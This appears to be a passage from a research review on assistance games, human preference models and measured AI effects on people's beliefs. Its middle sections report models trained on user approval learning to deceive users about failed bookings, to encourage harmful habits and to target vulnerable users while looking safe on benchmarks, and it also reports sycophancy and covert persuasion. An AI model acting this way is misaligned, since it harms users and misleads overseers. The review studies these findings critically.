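People's preferences can shift to match choices they only think they made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they had "chosen" a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues (2013) let people choose again between the same pairs after the swaps. Participants became more likely to choose the faces they had first rejected, and rated them as more attractive even when judging each face separately. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this result, because the preferences moved away from what people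 had originally chosen.

Few people have firm opinions about strangers' faces or unfamiliar art prints. According to Kanwal and Tran, choosing changes preferences most often when they are initially weak or uncertain. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) looked for the effect with real money. Participants first compared a lottery with one that was obviously better or worse, which let the researchers randomly assign people to choose or reject the first lottery. Participants then compared the same lottery with a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Over eight such comparisons, people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them. The main analysis included 586 people, enough for a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

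This result doesn't rule out changes after difficult choices, since choosing an obviously better lottery is easy. But a different kind of experiment has cast doubt on the traditional explanation, dissonance theory. Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some of them against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more, but the main analyses didn't support this.

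A fixed θ may therefore be a reasonable approximation in an assistance game when people have firm preferences and the interaction is short. It is less safe when an assistant helps someone choose among unfamiliar things, because the person's early choices may partly create the preferences that the assistant infers from them.

### Mistakes around a true preference

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover the preferences behind them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. It means working out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, including the patient's tendencies to misjudge probabilities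 and to give losses extra weight. She then removes those tendencies and follows the preferences that remain.

An assistance game has the same structure, with θ as the purified preference and the human model describing the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the preference from the mistakes. Infante and colleagues also raise the possibility that no purified preference exists.

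Infante and colleagues argue that purification divides a person into an inner rational agent with consistent preferences and a psychological shell that gets in its way. Economists who use the method rarely explain how the inner agent would form its preferences. To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, but with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and perfect self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. These facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, and purifying Joe's choices won't reveal a hidden preference for either.

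The argument doesn't apply to every inconsistency. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest one. Infante and colleagues accept that these choices can reasonably be called mistakes, because price is a standard that doesn't depend on the customer's preferences. There is no comparable standard for how much a mug is worth to someone.

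People can sometimes purify their own preferences, as the statistician Leonard Savage did with a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. It offers a choice between Gambles 1 and 2, and another between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
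| **Gamble 2** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 3** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, and the other tickets offer the same choice in both pairs. His own theory of rational choice therefore required him to prefer either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4. He switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead would have made him equally consistent, so a machine correcting the inconsistency for him would have had to guess which preference to change.

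*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) argues that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. Beck defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This answers the psychological objection, because a consistent set of preferences can serve as a standard for someone even if it doesn't already exist in their mind. But as Savage's case shows, there may be more than one consistent set.

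### Good use of limited thought

In their theory of resource rationality, the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people make roughly the best use of the mental resources they have. Since thinking takes time and effort, people should tend to think in whichever way gives the greatest expected benefit from the resulting decision after subtracting that time and effort. Many apparent biases could result from sensible shortcuts.

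For example, suppose the student who priced bets A and B values each bet at its average result, but has to find that value by starting from the prize and adjusting. Each adjustment halves the remaining error and is worth making only if it removes at least 100 points. For bet A he starts at 1,600, and three adjustments take him to 992, 689 and 537. A fourth would remove only 76 points, so he stops and bids 537. For bet B he starts at 400, which is already within 14 points of its value, so he bids 400. In this account he bids more for A even though he values B slightly more. His real bids were close to these figures, averaging 567 for A and 400 for B.

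A machine that knew this procedure could infer people's values from their bids. An assistance game could then include the biases in its human model as useful information about how people think. A weakness of this approach is that different assumptions can produce the same bids. The cost of 100 points is made up, and any cost between 76 and 152 would give the same result. Someone who really valued bet A at 537 and made no adjustments would also bid the same amount. To test the explanation, researchers need separate evidence about the cost of thinking, such as whether bids fall when people have more time or more to gain from accuracy.

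Resource rationality may also explain part of the effect of choosing on preferences. Lee and Holyoak (2024) study this effect as value refinement, in which people work out more precisely how much they like each option while deciding. That fits the findings that uncertain preferences change most and that preferences do not change after choices between lotteries when one is obviously better. It fits choice blindness less well, since people came to prefer faces they had rejected after deliberating. A better explanation may be that people infer what they like partly from what they remember choosing, and the experimenters had given them a false memory.

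*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for models of people that allow for limited thinking, for values that people can't measure on one scale, and for preferences that people construct. A theory of efficient thinking addresses mainly the first. It can predict that someone will ask $7.12 to sell a mug and offer $3.12 to buy the same one. But if both prices are honest attempts to answer a question the person had never considered, the theory can't identify either as the true value.

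Asking the person doesn't fully solve this because, as Kanwal and Tran write, "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". An assistant has to choose a wording, and people tend to name a higher price when asked "Would you sell your mug?" than when asked "Would you rather have a mug or the money?" It could ask both questions and treat the answers as a range. If one person gave both of the median prices, the assistant could safely sell the mug for $8 or buy one for $3. For any price between the two answers, it would have no settled preference to act on, much like the robot that Benavoli and colleagues designed for people who can't rank two jobs.

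## Experiments with assistants that hold a wrong model of the person

Most experiments on assistants with a wrong model of the person use simulated people, because an experimenter who programs a simulated person's reward can check whether the assistant infers it correctly, which nobody can do for a real person. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people about their rewards doesn't solve this, because an experimenter who is wrong about people's biases will also misinterpret their answers. Experiments with real people therefore usually assign a goal and measure how well the assistant helps participants reach it.

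### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and random error, in 20 small artificial worlds. For seven of the eight, a robot that modelled the departure correctly could learn more from the person's behaviour than from that of a perfectly rational person.

In a driving simulation, a robot tried to work out which of four rewards a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward, so the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behavior gave the robot about half the information it needed to identify the reward, equivalent to ruling out two of the four possibilities.

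A robot with the wrong model of the person could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the distant reward isn't much larger. But in many cases, a robot that modelled the right type of bias and misjudged its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

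In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. They proved that a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward, but their proof relies on a hypothetical person who is biased towards exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. Under a technical condition that rules out such people, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. This result is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors, partly because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward. That assumption excludes cases like the kitchen payments, which have no effect on behaviour.

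Most of Hong and colleagues' experiments used simulated biases, but one used recordings of ten people playing the video game *Lunar Lander*. The robot had to infer where the player was trying to land. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which would mislead a robot that expected near-perfect flying. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined data, then gave the robot a series of human models, ranging from a near-perfect player to an exact copy of the program. The closer the model was to the program, the more accurately the robot located the landing pad, with no sudden failures. Although the data came from real people, the robot was inferring the goal of a program with one fixed way of playing.

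### Learning the bias along with the goal

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023), the assistant starts without knowing the person's bias. It considers a range of possible biases and rewards, and updates both as it watches how the person responds to advice. "Zero-shot" means that it has never seen the person tackle this problem. It can only make suggestions, and the person decides what to do.

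In one test, simulated travellers planned a day trip by choosing among 100 attractions. About half the travellers had a bias that stopped them from adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. When a traveller ignored a suggestion, the assistant had to judge whether the place was unappealing or just too far away.

Suppose a traveller has a 50 percent chance of having this bias and, independently, a 50 percent chance of liking museums. The assistant suggests a distant museum. Unbiased travellers accept 90 percent of the time if they like museums and 10 percent of the time if they don't, while biased travellers always refuse. After a refusal, an assistant that ignores the possibility of bias lowers its estimate of the chance that the traveller likes museums to 10 percent. An assistant that allows for bias lowers it only to 37 percent, and can learn more by suggesting a museum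 nearby.

After 18 interactions with the traveller, the advising assistant produced significantly better plans than assistants that took over the planning, across 75 simulated trips. Versions that assumed every traveller had the bias, or that none did, performed significantly worse than the one that learned it. A version that could also change the plan directly outperformed the alternatives after 8 interactions, but the traveller could no longer block its bad decisions.

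In another test, a simulated manager who overestimated or underestimated demand had to decide how much of three products to make.

| Who makes the decisions | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| The manager alone | 123.7 |
| An assistant that takes over but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| An assistant that watches the manager and then takes over | 165.6 |
| The manager, with an assistant that can both advise and act | 175.0 |
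| The manager, with an assistant that only advises | 185.5 |
| A machine that already knows the true reward | 187.6 |

These tests are close to a best case for learning biases, because the simulated people followed the same model that the assistant used. The designers told the assistant which biases were possible, so it only had to learn whether each person had them, or how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies when the assistant has no such information. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test an assistant with a wrong model of the person and that a perfect model of a human is unlikely. They also warn that some biases could lead people to follow bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them.

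### Users who signal on purpose

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac assume a much more capable user. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and the person adds one block, then the robot adds another. The shape can be wide, with both new blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each misplaced block loses 1.

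Suppose the robot starts with a 20 percent probability that the person wants the wide shape. A person who wants the wide shape has to add a side block, but one who wants the tall shape could start with a side block or a top block. A robot that takes actions at face value therefore raises the probability of the wide shape only to 33 percent when it sees a side block, so it adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a top block, the robot adds a side block and again completes the tall shape, so nothing the person does will produce the wide one.

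Lazarski and Fisac's robot treats each action as a deliberate signal, so it interprets a side block as a request for the wide shape and a top block as a request for the tall one. Signalling takes no extra effort, because someone who wants the tall shape can just as easily start with the top block. But the robot's advantage depends on people signalling, as the average scores show.

| | Robot takes actions at face value | Robot expects signals |
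|---|---|---|
| **Person signals deliberately** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| **Person picks any useful block at random** | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The theorem behind this method assumes that the person shares the robot's prior, works out how a simpler robot would react to each action, and almost never makes a mistake. The paper checks the method only by calculation on the block example, with no participants. It acknowledges earlier concerns that robots of this kind are more sensitive to whether people intend to signal, but replies that they also give people more control. They do in the block example, where only the robot that expects signals builds the wide shape. But a person who wants the tall shape and doesn't know the convention gets the wrong one half the time.

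### Sharing a kitchen with real people

A wrong model of the other player is more dangerous in cooperation than in competition. An agent that expects a perfect opponent plans for the worst, so the opponent's mistakes can only help it. But if it expects a perfect partner, it may choose a plan that fails badly when the partner makes a mistake. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they serve.

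The team trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with other AI agents. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings into two sets. They trained another agent with a human model, a program that imitated the players in one set. They then tested all the agents with a simulated person, a program that imitated the players in the other set. The agents trained only with AI partners did very well with each other but much worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the simulated person than they did.

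The team then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In one kitchen, the agents trained with AI partners would only go round a ring in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Scores can understate the harm from a bad human model, because people do extra work to make up for it.

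The experiment doesn't show that an agent needs an accurate model of people. Carroll and colleagues thought training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and later studies support this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to work with partners that followed many conventions. In a test with 25 people, it scored higher than the average for an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training, and its agent coordinated better than five earlier ones in a study with 73 people.

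In all these studies, the agents already knew the goal, because both players were trying to maximize the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although this takes many extra moves. An agent trained only with partners who maximize the score ruins this player's plan. Training with partners who follow different conventions doesn't help if they all want the same thing.

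### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has about 10⁴⁰⁰. The goal is a house, shown as a transparent blueprint that only the person can see. The person and the assistant both place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 block space, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

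An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this abandons the shared reward and could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from working and do the work itself.

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible moves and their results. Those simulations require the rules and the score. AssistanceZero has no access to the score, so it plans using a neural network trained to predict which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. A simulated builder working alone finished 71 percent of the house with 200 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the pair finished 80 percent, and the builder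 took 158 actions.

To choose a human model, the team recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as their assistant. They measured how well each model predicted the actions of people building alone, and how quickly it built houses on its own. The table shows the two near-optimal models and the best model of each other type.

| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
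|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The near-optimal models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitating models predicted actions well but built more slowly than people, probably because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning came close to people on both measures.

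The team also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The two near-optimal models produced the worst assistants, and the combined models produced the best. This is good evidence against assuming rationality, but all of it comes from simulated builders. Only the assistant trained with the chosen combined model later worked with real people.

In that study, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an expert human assistant, and once with an AI assistant trained to imitate recordings of an expert. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitating assistant's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero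 than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's useful behaviors emerged without explicit programming, such as often removing similar blocks after a person broke one or two wrong ones.

The result shows that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people in a complicated task, even with a human model based on only five players. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat other training methods. The assistant trained by imitation learned from just nine sessions with an expert, and the team didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

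### Simulated users as training partners

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with a language model playing the user, perhaps after learning from real conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) shows how much learning from real conversations can matter. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of a small language model to help simulated users whose intentions the copies couldn't see. The copies' training differed only in the simulated user. Other language models, which could see the intentions, scored the conversations.

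In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with a language model playing the user to the original assistant only 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 58 percent when the simulated user had first learned from real users' messages. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a better assistant on a benchmark of real requests, but a larger model that had learned from real messages did. Suh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to role-players being predictable and cooperative, whereas real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. A more capable simulated user doesn't necessarily behave more like a person, and the best simulated builders were similarly poor stand-ins for Minecraft players.

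Training with simulated users can still work, especially in a narrow task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant this way to ask questions about unclear requests, then tested it with 76 people. Its questions increased the results' similarity to a reference description by an average of 0.035, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained version. People also answered fewer questions, 2.8 on average compared with 4.9. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) recruits real people to validate its simulated shoppers.

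### Goals that the experimenter chose

In the Minecraft study, θ was a blueprint on the participant's screen, so participants knew exactly what to build, and neither they nor the assistant could change the blueprint. If someone had decided halfway through that the house needed a bigger window, the score would have counted every block they removed as a mistake. An assistant that steered people towards wanting simpler houses would have gained nothing, so the study could not test whether assistants learn to do this.

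*Overcooked* and *Lunar Lander* also give the player a goal. They are good tests of whether a human model predicts how people pursue a known goal, and assuming near-perfect behaviour worked badly even under these easy conditions. But such experiments can't test whether people have a fixed reward and know what it is, because the experimenter makes both assumptions true by setting the goal. They offer little guidance on how to help someone who gives conflicting answers about what they prefer, like the student who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

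The chatbot studies are closer to everyday use, but they have a similar limitation. Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred, and people may prefer one that flatters them. The clarification study measured similarity to a reference, in rounds that lasted about seven minutes. Neither measure would detect a user who got what they asked for and regretted it a month later. To detect such regret, researchers would have to let people bring their own goals and follow those people long enough to see whether their goals change.

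## Measured effects of AI systems on what people think and want

An AI system can change what someone believes, chooses or wants. If an assistant convinces a commuter that the bus is faster than driving, the commuter may take the bus that morning. But they may have wanted a quick journey all along, so the new belief and choice don't show that they want anything new. Critics who object to a fixed θ worry most about lasting changes in what people want, as when a feed gives its user a taste for gossip. Most experiments have instead measured beliefs and choices, and they show large effects from single conversations that mostly fade within months.

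### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model learns to manipulate people when its training rewards it for pleasing them. A second language model stood in for real users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After every round, the team trained the model on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process.

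| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in therapy is tempted to gamble, steal or take drugs | Support for the temptation | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking software fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
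| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and other models of up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

In therapy, many real users would prefer honest advice. The team therefore made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 percent were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because treating the two groups differently gets the highest score. Suppose users give 1 point for a reply they like and 0 for one they don't, and that gameable users like only encouragement while the rest like only good advice. Good advice for everyone then averages 0.98 points,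 encouragement for everyone averages 0.02, and giving each group what it likes averages 1.

In that experiment, the model could read notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent. Even when the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red. In another version, half the users were gameable and their opening messages didn't distinguish them from the others, so the model had to judge from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

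Neither of the main remedies worked reliably. Williams and colleagues first mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

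These experiments show that models can learn manipulative strategies through ordinary training when the feedback rewards them. They can't show how many real people give such feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as booking software that always fails. The researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the model mostly exploits how users already give ratings and doesn't change their values. Longer conversations might have given the model a stronger incentive to change its users, but training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable for the researchers to test this.

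### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the same problem reached real users on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophancy included not only flattery but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

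OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its training used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This fits the earlier argument by Carroll and colleagues that a model has an incentive to flatter people who judge an answer right after reading it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. But a personality tailored to each user would not necessarily be safer, since tailoring also allowed the simulated therapist to target gameable users.

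The incident is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make a widely used model flatter people, but much weaker evidence about the effect on those people, who may not act on impulse even when a model urges them to. The flattery was easy to notice because so many users saw it, and a model that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use longer.

### What one conversation can do

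Researchers have measured effects on real people by instructing AI systems to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

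| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered much less, and people who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

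Agreement with a policy depends on both beliefs about what the policy will do and preferences about the results. Since extra claims made the AI more persuasive, much of the change may have been in beliefs. Research on conspiracy theories supports this reading. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade them, reduced their belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points, roughly as much as an AI that was told to persuade. An AI told to persuade without evidence reduced belief much less.

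Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford academic Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Rating scales can't separate the two, because an honest argument and a lie can change someone's rating by the same amount.

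Hackenburg and colleagues also measured an action, donating to charity. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

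Most of these effects did not last. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on the people who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants made a new decision about giving to the charity, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

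*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to increase it had no detectable effect. Laboratory studies suggest that making a choice changes weak preferences more than firm ones, so an assistant that makes people less sure of their views could make them easier to influence later.

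### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a setup similar to a booking assistant that earns commission. They had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so about 20 percent of readers would choose one by chance.

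| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
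| Chatbot tried to persuade readers and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Promotion by position had little effect, while persuasion almost tripled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to that share.

Readers could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers next revealed which books they had promoted and let readers decide again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

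Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real interest in the books. Alternatively, many readers might have liked several books about equally, in which case steering them from one to another did them little harm. The experiment measured readers' choices and how much they valued them soon afterwards, so it can't show whether their taste in books changed. An equally persuasive chatbot that steered people towards an unsuitable mortgage could do much more harm.

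### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a persuasive AI. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), two survey experiments with 19,145 people, language models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Joshua Kalla then helped run a test under more ordinary conditions, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

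- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

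The comparison doesn't show that covert persuasion is weak in itself, because someone who rarely mentions economic policy would have met few of the chatbot's arguments in eight weeks, whereas the open conversation was all about the policy. The result is a better guide to how a chatbot can affect opinions on subjects its users seldom raise than on subjects they raise every day, such as their health or work. The covert chatbot also followed a fixed instruction, while the models that Williams and colleagues trained learned by trial and error which users to target.

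Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. This is a reason to doubt that laboratory effects translate directly into votes. It is less reassuring about shopping, where most people in the book experiment didn't notice when a chatbot steered them.

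### What carries over to assistance games

None of these systems was designed to solve an assistance game. Williams and colleagues rewarded their models for the rating itself, whereas a machine in an assistance game would treat a rating only as evidence of what the person wants. If the person wants a flight and the booking failed, the machine gains nothing by lying about it, even if the lie would please the person. The training experiments therefore support treating approval as evidence, as the framework's proponents recommend. But this helps only if the machine's model of the human is right. A machine built on the assumption that people approve only of what is good for them will treat a gambler's thumbs-up as evidence that the gambler wants to gamble more.

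The persuasion experiments show how much a conversation can change people's minds, but not whether an assistance-game machine would try to change them, because the researchers told the systems to persuade. Such a machine could still influence people unintentionally, since even an AI that only supplies facts can change beliefs. If the machine doesn't account for its own influence, it will misinterpret the choices people make afterward.

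Suppose a reader is equally likely to enjoy thrillers or not. Without a recommendation, readers who enjoy thrillers pick a particular thriller 80 percent of the time, and other readers pick it 20 percent of the time. When the assistant praises the book, these figures rise to 90 and 60 percent. A reader who picks the book after hearing the praise therefore has a 60 percent chance of enjoying thrillers. An assistant whose model of the reader leaves out the effect of its praise will put the chance at 80 percent and recommend more thrillers than it should.

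These experiments don't refute the assumption of a fixed θ, because people's beliefs and choices can change while their wants stay the same. The effects fade, which gives the assumption some support, at least for political opinions and donations after a single conversation. But the fading also means that what people say and choose just after talking to an assistant, which is what the assistant learns from, can be a poor guide to what they will think a few months later.

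## Philosophical arguments against satisfying preferences as the goal

Knowing exactly what someone wants does not settle whether a machine should provide it. Russell's first principle relies on preference satisfaction, the view that acting well for someone means giving them what they prefer. AI researchers often make the same assumption without stating it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Philosophers have disputed the assumption for decades, and some writers on AI now do too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough.

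### Preferences based on mistakes

A patient may ask for a herbal remedy because they believe it will cure an infection that only an antibiotic can cure. The preference depends on a false belief, so satisfying it won't help. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) adds that people choose things that harm them because of addiction, because they give too little weight to the future, or because they want to hurt themselves.

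Russell's definition of a preference in *Human Compatible* (2019) answers much of this objection. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in as much detail as if they were living it, and then saying which life they prefer. The patient would stay ill in one film and recover in the other, and would choose to recover. The request for the remedy is then only evidence of what the patient wants, and a machine with a good model of the patient's beliefs need not act on it. Similarly, if an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, Russell expects a machine watching him to learn that he wants his children to succeed, and to look for ways to help them that don't hurt anyone else.

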